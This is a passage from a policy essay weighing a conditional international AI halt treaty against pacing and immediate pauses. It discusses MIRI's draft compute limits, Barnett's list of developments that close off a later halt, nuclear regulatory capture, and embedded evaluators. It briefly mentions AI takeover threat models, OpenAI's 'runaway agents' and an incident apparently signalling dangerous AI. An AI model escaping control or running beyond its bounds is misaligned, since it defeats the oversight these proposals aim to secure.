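Lifland's figures for the 60 to 90 day wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that it applies throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly automates its own development. All the figures for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls them highly uncertain.

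The underlying forecasts are also sensitive to their assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant in which AI is slower to learn which research results have real value outside the experiment. In that variant, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. This 20-month change is several times as large as any delay from a waiting period. A model can be badly wrong about a date and still be roughly right about how far a rule would move it, but it would be unwise to write a treaty around these estimates.

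They are still good enough for comparing sizes. Amodei's recommended wait would gain months, and only the cap comes close to his year or two. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable policy.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may well be right about how much it sets Anthropic back, even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The model also omits some of the benefits. Anthropic says it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems.

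Such limits may help a conditional treaty most by preserving lead time. In the earlier illustration, a trigger set 12 months before the danger left only six months once AI had doubled the speed of research, just enough for a halt. METR's finding about Anthropic makes that doubling look realistic. If a cap held the speedup to 50%, the same trigger would leave eight months. Immediate limits can therefore make a later trigger more workable, so the choice between them is less stark than either side suggests.

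### Häggström and the case for stopping alone

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that slowing down is the wrong response and that the only safe option is to stop. After Amodei's first essay, he compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, with no idea where the edge is. In this analogy, Amodei proposed slowing to about 50 km/h. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) concluded in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

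He supported this with a calculation. Suppose Anthropic goes through six more generations of AI between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where it can no longer stop its AI. If each generation waits 14 days and no progress happens during the waits, the policy delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers these assumptions optimistic, and the models' estimates support his view. Research continues during the waits, and the estimated delay for a 14-day period is less than half as long.

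The fog argument was about pacing, but it is at least as damaging to a conditional treaty, which does not slow development until the trigger. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the driver can see nothing. In ordinary fog, it makes sense to slow down until the car can stop within the distance the driver can see. The Hugging Face incident suggests that people can sometimes see danger a little way ahead, though OpenAI took more than seven weeks to react to the first signs. Slowing down helps if warnings are usually like that, but only stopping helps if the next dangerous model gives no warning.

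Häggström also criticizes Amodei for recommending 60 to 90 days while adopting 14, and for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, unconditionally. This puts him on the side of those who think companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI should stop alone and tell the public why, a strategy known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opened the debate over SURA by arguing against it. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in favor of it.

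Stopping alone would probably have little direct effect. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, the others would soon pass the point where the first one stopped. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its scaling policy. The case for stopping alone therefore depends mostly on whether it would influence governments or competitors. A company that gave up its position among the leaders would warn of the danger far more convincingly than any essay, and this might sway them. No company has tried it, and it is hard to say how likely it is to work.

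The AI Futures Project makes a similar bet at the level of countries. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. The condition in this plan determines when to resume, so the United States would have to make sacrifices before it had a partner. A conditional treaty would require little sacrifice from any country until others had joined.

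### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been wasted

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that the benefits of AI are great, and that AI can be built safely.

The second reason is strong if Amodei's expectations are right. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A halt of several years would then lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. But any decision about a halt also has to account for the chance of catastrophe, and Amodei himself would accept a year or two of delay to lower it.

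The third reason is the weakest. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it, and that Amodei's position depends on operational excellence and moderate caution being enough. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He expects that many years of slowdown are needed, longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. If he is right, neither Amodei's pacing nor a short halt under a conditional treaty would be enough.

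Amodei also argues that a pause in 2023 would have had little point because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares slowing down to study their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

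This supports a conditional treaty to some extent. It implies that a halt is more useful if it comes late, when researchers have capable models to study, and that the immediate pause Barten and Meindertsma demanded in July 2023 would have been too early. Their pause might have prevented developers from building the models that researchers are now learning from.

But time is useful for more than alignment research. Governments could have spent a pause in 2023 building up AI safety institutes, working out how to verify compliance and negotiating the treaty they still lack. None of that requires a dangerous model, and much of it takes years. Amodei himself says that society would benefit from more time for public deliberation, which was presumably also true in 2023.

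The argument also does little to justify waiting. By Amodei's account, current models are capable enough to be worth studying, so the condition that was missing in 2023 has now been met. Someone could argue for waiting because the models of 2027 will be more informative, but the same argument would apply every year until a model was too dangerous to study. To use Amodei's argument, proponents would need to say how much researchers can still learn from current models, and why a trigger should wait until they have learned it.

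## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty: halt first, resume on conditions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to halt first and decide later whether it is safe to resume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty by members of MIRI's governance team. Its fifteen articles would require the United States, China and any country that joins them to stop training new frontier models as soon as the agreement takes effect. The draft only sketches the conditions for resuming, which might include years of success in solving alignment problems.

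The paper answers the objection "Why not wait and pause later?" by arguing that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that a halt is much easier to enforce before a dangerous model exists. This answer applies to any conditional treaty, though the paper was not written about the Existential Risk Observatory's treaty in particular.

### What the draft would stop

The limits on training depend on how much computation a developer wants to use:

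- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must show its code and data to the coalition's technical body and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both give written permission at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the technical body makes an exception, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars.
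- Further training of a model that already exists is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

MIRI would allow less than a tenth of the computation that went into GPT-4, the model PauseAI chose as its limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 had done so by 2025. The gap in capability is smaller, because better methods now get more out of the same computation. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, used only three times MIRI's limit.

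To enforce this, countries would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into monitored facilities. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them. The draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

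The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make up for the missing computation. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training of general models, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and be stationed inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. It probably still is, since a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new algorithm unnoticed.

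### Why the draft counts computation

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states that limiting what models can do would be preferable to limiting the computation used to train them. But it explains that developers only learn a model's capabilities after training it, when it may be too late to contain. They can estimate the computation before they start, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips.

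Training computation is a rough measure of a model's capability. A model trained on better data with better algorithms can outperform one that used more computation, and nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. MIRI admits it is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP, its proposed limit, is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. Given this uncertainty, it wants the limit well below the frontier, even though it believed the frontier models of 2025 did not yet pose the danger the treaty is meant to prevent.

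Models can also become more capable by running longer on each problem, which takes computation but no training. The draft allows this, so its limits could fail even if everyone obeyed them.

A conditional treaty that uses tests as its trigger measures something closer to the danger than compute, but only during or after training. The Observatory's provisions also contain a compute threshold, but exceeding it only leads to inspection, whereas exceeding the threshold in MIRI's draft makes the training illegal. MIRI's rule requires much less judgment from inspectors, but it also forbids many models that would have turned out to be harmless.

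### One doubtful model under two treaties

Suppose a company wants to train a general model with 10²⁶ FLOP. On the best available evidence, the model's chance of causing a disaster is between 0.0001% and 1%, and further tests do not narrow the range. The table compares MIRI's draft with a conditional treaty that stops training only after a finding of unacceptable risk.

| Step | Conditional treaty | MIRI's draft |
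|---|---|---|
| The company applies to train | It accepts inspections and begins | It may not begin |
| Inspectors look for danger | They test the model as it develops | They have no such model to test |
| The evidence stays inconclusive | Training continues | The ban continues |
| Somebody wants a different outcome | They must show that the risk is unacceptable | They must persuade the technical body to make an exception, which the United States or China can veto |
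| The model would have been safe | People get its benefits | People lose its benefits |
| The model would have been dangerous | It exists, and the parties must contain it | It does not exist |

The evidence is the same in both columns, so the outcome depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. The draft's definitions explicitly presume that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a company could not defend itself by arguing that its model was harmless.

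Agreement about the stakes would not settle the case either. Suppose both camps accept that wrongly allowing the model would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly stopping it. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of disaster is above about 0.1%. But 0.1% lies inside the range, so the inspectors still cannot tell which choice is better, and the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

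The two treaties also differ in what inspectors can learn. The conditional treaty lets them keep studying the model, although it may become dangerous while they do so. The draft limits them to smaller or older models, so the safety of larger ones could remain unproven for a very long time. Opponents of regulation can reasonably object that the draft requires proof of safety but bans the most direct way to get it, which is to build the larger models and test them. MIRI can answer that no other field would let people test something by building it if it might kill everyone.

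A conditional treaty could adopt MIRI's approach for the riskiest models by requiring a safety case before training. The company in the example would then have to stop, since it cannot show that the risk is low.

### How governments could lose the means to stop

A treaty that accepts a halt in principle and postpones it assumes that governments will still be able to carry it out. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines that assumption. Barnett is one of the draft's authors, and he lists 15 developments that would make it harder or impossible to restrain AI. These are some of the main ones:

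| Development | Effect on a later halt | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to secret sites and many small owners | Inspectors cannot find enough of them | Difficult |
| Developers learn to train across many small clusters | Large training runs become easier to hide | Difficult |
| Algorithms keep improving | Dangerous models need less computation | Almost impossible |
| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Inspectors must control its use as well as training | Almost impossible |
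| Society comes to depend on AI | A halt becomes unpopular and expensive | Difficult |
| States refuse foreign inspections | No country can trust another's halt | Reversible |

The fourth development is the worst for a conditional treaty, because by the time a test finds that a model is dangerous, the model already exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. According to Barnett, nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Even if the parties halted all training on the day of the finding, they would still have to monitor every computer able to run the model.

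Improving algorithms are a slower threat, though how much slower is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose the first dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the requirement falls threefold each year, developers could match that model with 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over four years, and with 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week, after a little over eight. If it falls sixtyfold each year, they could reach the same two points after a little over one year and a little over two years.

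The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI and measures how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that someone else has already reached. That is the right measure for this example, but 60 is the highest of the estimates. Even under the lowest, inspections of large data centers would stop being enough in less than a decade unless governments also restrict research.

Barnett finds no clear point of no return for any of these developments and thinks governments may recognize one only after passing it. This makes waiting risky, but it also means he cannot show that a halt this year is necessary.

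### Monitoring now, halting later

Proponents of a conditional treaty can reply that only the halt needs to wait. Under the Observatory's provisions, for example, inspections would begin at once. Governments could register chips and learn to monitor them before knowing whether a halt would be necessary.

Barnett's recommendations support this. He wants governments to track chips, keep their production concentrated, develop ways to monitor them, and require companies to report capabilities and incidents. He says these measures are not a halt and would cost relatively little today. MIRI's research agenda likewise favored building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict AI, with an international halt "at some point in the future". MIRI and the treaty's proponents therefore agree on much of what governments should do first.

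The reply is strong for hardware but weaker for everything else. Barnett considers five of his 15 developments almost impossible to reverse, and all five concern algorithms or models rather than chips. Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they cannot erase researchers' knowledge of a better algorithm or prove that a dangerous model has been deleted. Monitoring therefore keeps a later halt possible only if the halt is triggered before such a model exists.

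That moment may already have passed. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help develop a directly harmful one. Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research, and that threshold is uncomfortably close to Barnett's definition, though not identical.

This is a problem for MIRI too. Its draft lets people keep running existing models, which MIRI justified by saying that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through use alone. If newer models can, the draft needs controls on how people use them. MIRI wanted to avoid such controls because they are more invasive and harder to verify.

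Proponents could improve their treaty by adding a second trigger for a halt, based on whether a halt is still enforceable. It could apply if inspectors lost track of more than a set number of chips, or if developers learned to train a frontier model on clusters too small to inspect. Both are easier to measure than danger. Opponents of regulation would correctly object that the treaty could then stop AI without any sign that a model was unsafe. The parties would have to decide whether keeping the option to stop justifies halting without such evidence.

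### What an early halt would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up useful capabilities, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and ends America's lead in AI. Amodei's argument about diseases that AI could cure is especially strong against their draft, because they think the halt might have to last for decades. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

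They answer that people would keep today's models and could still develop specialized AI for medicine, science and industry. This would preserve much of the benefit but not all of it, since general models may make discoveries that specialized ones cannot. The authors also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to justify a halt. That figure is high compared with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where experts gave a 10% chance only to a catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress, and one that need not kill everyone. A much smaller chance of extinction could still justify a halt, but the authors would then need to say more about how they weigh it against decades of lost progress.

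A halt could also slow the alignment research that is meant to end it. Amodei thinks alignment researchers learn most from capable models, and the draft would bar them from training new ones. They could still study existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations. The authors reject the more ambitious plan of building stronger AI to do alignment research, because that AI might be out of control.

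Weak political support may be the biggest practical problem. It was one of Barten's reasons for moving from an immediate pause to a conditional treaty, and Hubinger's observation about limits on future models also suggests that support is a problem. In his talk, Scher compared AI with the gases that governments banned to protect the ozone layer. He said the market for those gases was worth about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia's stock alone was worth $4 trillion. These figures measure different things, and he guessed that the AI industry is roughly 30 times as large as the market for those gases was, which is still much more to give up.

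MIRI agrees that the political will does not exist yet, but answers that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a near miss could change it. In the meantime it suggests a gradual path. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin to track chips. Later they would notify each other of large training runs, and only after that would they negotiate limits. This is sensible diplomacy, but it means that MIRI's halt would not come first. Frontier training would continue through the early stages, with no trigger that obliged anyone to stop, so a conditional treaty could be stricter for several years.

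The last objection, which the AI researcher Nora Belrose raised in 2023, is that a pause would make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely once it was lifted. If chips and ideas accumulate while training large models is banned, developers can combine them all at once when the halt ends. If algorithms improved threefold each year during a five-year halt, the same amount of computation would be about 240 times as effective by the end. Society would then face years' worth of changes in a few months, with less chance to learn from small failures.

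The draft addresses both parts of this argument. Its limits on research are meant to keep ideas from accumulating, and its Executive Council, which the United States and China would run, may cap chip production to prevent stockpiling. The argument is therefore much weaker against this draft than against a pause that limits only training. But the cap is optional, and Scher expects the ban on research to be hard to verify. If the agreement collapsed, a country that had cheated on research could have a head start. A country that withdraws would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government that had decided to race would have little reason to comply.

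Halting late also creates a build-up problem, because companies will have more chips and better algorithms by the time a conditional treaty's trigger is met. A country that then broke the halt could reach dangerous AI sooner than if it broke a halt that began now. People who worry about a jump in capabilities after a pause should want the parties to limit chips and research under either treaty, and to raise the limit on training gradually when it resumes.

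## Nuclear regulation and the fear of a captured or overcautious trigger body

Proponents of a conditional treaty cite nuclear power as an industry that inspectors keep safe. Barten compared his 0.002% limit to reactor safety, and Scholefield and colleagues cited a goal of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and can order them to shut down. Opponents of regulation often think the Commission made reactors so slow and expensive to build that Americans kept burning coal. The Commission does roughly what a trigger body would have to do, so its history is a good test of the fear that such a body would fall to regulatory capture or become overcautious.

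Few people have raised this fear about a conditional treaty itself. In 2026, critics raised it mostly about Amodei's plan to pace the frontier and about American proposals for mandatory audits. Like a conditional treaty, both would give somebody the power to judge AI companies' models, so much of the criticism also applies to a treaty.

### Two ways for a regulator to go wrong

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The Independent Institute's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* explains the mechanism with the example of a rule that takes $5 from each of a million customers and gives it to one firm. The firm will lobby hard for the $5 million, but hardly any customer will fight the rule over $5.

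A captured regulator can keep competitors out. According to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carriers, or major airlines, in 40 years. The board also controlled fares, so airlines competed on luxury. A speaker in Chicago Booth's *Who Will Regulate the Regulators* recalls that first-class passengers had a piano bar.

Capture can also make a regulator lax. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes how the agency in charge of offshore drilling accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. A trigger body could clear dangerous models from the leading companies or halt their small rivals' models without good reason.

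Bribery is probably a smaller worry than subtle social influence, such as closeness between officials and the people they regulate. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and found that capture in established democracies usually works this way. Critics also accuse the Federal Aviation Administration of capture because it let manufacturers such as Boeing do part of its safety certification (Wang, 2026, *In Defense of the Revolving Door*). Delegating such work is tempting when companies know more than the regulator, as AI companies do.

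Safety advocates could capture a regulator too. Kiesling's *What is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition under which any special interest can do it. Advocates' influence can also combine with industry's. Martin's *The intricacies of regulatory capture* recalls the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", for cases where people who profit from a ban benefit from others' moral campaign for it.

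A regulator can become too cautious without any lobbying. If an official approves a reactor and it melts down, everyone knows whom to blame, but if the official delays it for ten years and power companies burn coal in the meantime, the people who die from the smoke never learn that a different decision would have saved them. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, estimates that barriers to cheap nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. It adds that "if you squint", calls to regulate AI early look much like the old calls to regulate nuclear energy.

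### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 partly to remedy regulatory capture. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

The record since then looks bad for anyone who wanted more reactors. President Trump complained in a 2025 executive order that only two of the reactors authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that increasingly strict rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, after adjusting for inflation. Regulators often changed the rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while they paid interest on their loans.

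Other factors also hurt the American nuclear industry. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" factors, such as the supervision of workers, caused more than half of the rise in American reactor costs from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Utilities also stopped ordering reactors in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island led to much stricter rules. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and borrowing had become expensive.

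The two reactors in Trump's complaint, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, show how hard it is to assign blame. The Commission licensed them in 2012, and they opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the expected cost. In South Carolina, utilities spent about $9 billion on two reactors of the same design and abandoned them in 2017, although these were licensed too. Opponents of regulation can answer, probably rightly, that some of the "soft" costs are paperwork and supervision that the rules require. Regulation very likely raised costs a good deal, but it is much harder to show that regulation caused most of the increase, especially since South Korea, which also regulates its reactors, built them at falling cost.

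The Commission has also been too lenient. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the nozzles of the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the staff let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

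So the same agency was slow to approve new reactors and slow to stop an old one. This is probably the most useful lesson for a conditional treaty, because a trigger body would do both jobs. It would have to interrupt a training run on which a company had already spent billions, and later certify that training could safely resume. Pause advocates have reason to worry that it would be slow to stop training, and opponents of regulation that it would be slow to let training resume.

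### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

American politicians have tried to make the Commission faster. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, lowered fees for companies that want to build advanced reactors. It also required the Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

Trump's executive order of May 2025 went much further. He accused the Commission of guarding against remote risks without regard for the harm such caution could do. He gave it at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and told it to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed one of the commissioners. The Commission has since sped up, and in March 2026 it approved construction of an advanced reactor in Wyoming after finishing the safety review well ahead of schedule.

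This is decent evidence that a government can correct an overcautious regulator, though it took decades, and nobody will know for years whether the new reactors are cheap or safe. The correction also creates a risk, because a president who can dismiss commissioners for being too slow can use the same power against those who are careful about safety. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, warned that the rush to power AI data centers was weakening nuclear safety standards and the Commission's independence.

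A treaty's trigger body would answer to at least two governments, so no single president could control all of it. But each government could also block reforms, so an overcautious trigger body might stay overcautious even longer than the Commission did.

### Whether AI companies would want a halt

Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor, responded to Amodei's September essay within hours, accusing him of making the case for stopping open source and concentrating power with Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reproduces his post. Open-source developers let anyone download their models, so they compete with companies that charge for access. Two weeks earlier, he had predicted that people would use an article about OpenAI's runaway agents for the same purpose, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI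 safety story will be used to shut* (2026).

Carney (2026) made a similar accusation in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that the companies don't need to capture the rules because they created them. When Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Trump and Biden White Houses, proposed audits by independent expert bodies under government oversight, Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* called the sentence proposing this "the whole game". Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated, but not by rules that Anthropic and OpenAI design.

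Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argued in September that "the capture story for an AI pause doesn't fit". He meant that regulatory capture doesn't explain why AI companies would support a pause, and Cowen (2026) agreed with him in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*. Cowen thinks the heads of the leading companies sincerely worry about safety but worry even more about a rival winning the race. He points out that their spending on computing power was still increasing despite the talk of a pause.

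Stigler's theory supports Tabarrok here. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected existing airlines from new competitors while they kept selling tickets. A halt, by contrast, would stop the leading AI companies from making their next product while letting smaller developers below the compute threshold catch up.

Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, gives the best reason to doubt this. He thinks AI companies lose more money with each generation of models, so a moratorium would rescue them from a race none of them can safely leave. This could be true of a company running out of cash, but it doesn't describe Anthropic well, which had reported two profitable quarters in a row by September. It also doesn't explain why the companies keep buying so many chips.

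Tabarrok's point is therefore a strong argument against the claim that companies want a long halt, but a conditional treaty would also require audits and inspections, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The trigger body could treat open models more harshly even if no company had captured it, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Palihapitiya is right that such rules would hurt open source, even if he is wrong about Amodei's motives.

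The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

The question of who checks the companies became practical once Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

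Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejected the comparison with banking supervision. He argued that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that an evaluator who does the same work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to Anthropic, and that an organization that cannot attract such people will be outmatched. He thought the arrangement would look less like banking supervision than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

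Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to METR in particular. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has.

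The terms that Anthropic announced a month later answer some of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is better than the earlier arrangement, under which Anthropic could have vetoed a whole METR review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto in that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they based solely on the company's own report. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything.

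OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four outside assessors that OpenAI signed up in November but judged that their access fell short of this promise. This is a fairly clear case of Karpf's problem, that the company decides how much access to give when access is voluntary.

A treaty could solve this part by giving evaluators a legal right of access and penalizing refusals. It would do less about the rest. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, so outsiders need the same access as employees. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is one of OpenAI's four assessors, but the Hugging Face incident supports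 the argument. The trigger body would therefore need people who understand frontier models and work closely with those who build them. Chesterfield and colleagues would expect cultural capture under these conditions.

Public institutions may also come to depend on AI companies for what they need to do their work. Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026) summarizes an argument that AI companies can shape regulation because they control the information and digital infrastructure that officials use. A trigger body that ran its tests on a developer's computers, with the developer's software, would depend on that developer in this way.

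Higher pay and a ban on inspectors moving straight to companies they have inspected would help. But a strict ban would discourage some of the best candidates, and a less expert trigger body would probably make both kinds of error more often.

### What happened to the public institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes, which opened in late 2023, are the two best known and might form the core of a trigger body. Neither has shown clear signs of capture by AI companies, although both hired people who had worked at such companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had also worked at OpenAI.

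Christiano's appointment is also the best example of the opposite fear, that safety advocates could take over a trigger body through its staff. VentureBeat reported before the appointment that some employees of the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. He was very well qualified, and it would be hard to staff such a body without people who worry about AI. Still, an opponent of regulation could reasonably object if everyone who decided whether the trigger had been met came from the same small community.

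Elected governments had a much larger effect than either group. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime instead of issues such as bias. This changed little that matters for a treaty. The United States made a bigger change in June 2025, when its institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary presented this as a break with excessive regulation, and one of the center's new tasks was to protect American technology from burdensome regulation by foreign governments. An institute with that task would find it hard to act as a neutral judge under a treaty, particularly if it had to defend a Chinese finding against an American company.

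Governments can also be too quick to stop something. West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026) quotes a June 12, 2026, Reuters report on a government order that Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for all users and said the government had cited national security without giving specific details of its concern.

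On the seventh day of the pause, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that it had a slightly less than even chance of ending by July 1. The order is probably the closest example so far of a government stopping frontier AI, though it concerned the use of models rather than their training, so it was not the kind of halt a conditional treaty would require. Outsiders could not tell whether it was a false alarm, because they did not know what the alarm was about.

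### What a false alarm is worth

Even a trigger body that nobody had captured would make mistakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers train 500 frontier models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the other 490. It produces 9 true alarms and 49 false ones, and it misses one dangerous model. Although the test is right 90% of the time, only about one alarm in six is true, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

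If the trigger body halts every model that the test flags, it stops 9 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is more than 49 ÷ 9, or about 5.4, times as bad as halting a harmless one. An immediate pause would also stop the tenth dangerous model, but it would halt another 441 harmless ones. So it is better than the trigger only if missing a dangerous model is more than 441 times as bad as halting a harmless one.

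| Policy | Dangerous models missed | Needless halts | Best if a missed danger costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the test | 10 | 0 | Less than 5.4 times a needless halt |
| Halt every flagged model | 1 | 49 | Between 5.4 and 441 times |
| Halt every model | 0 | 490 | More than 441 times |

The middle range is wide, which helps proponents of a conditional treaty. Someone can think a missed danger is 10 times or 400 times as bad as a needless halt and still prefer the same policy.

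Many pause advocates would put the ratio far above this range. If a missed danger could kill everyone, almost no delay is as bad. In Häggström's analogy of a car near a cliff, he would stop however unlikely it was that the next few meters led over the edge. Others would want a pause at a lower ratio because they expect the test to miss much more than 10% of dangerous models.

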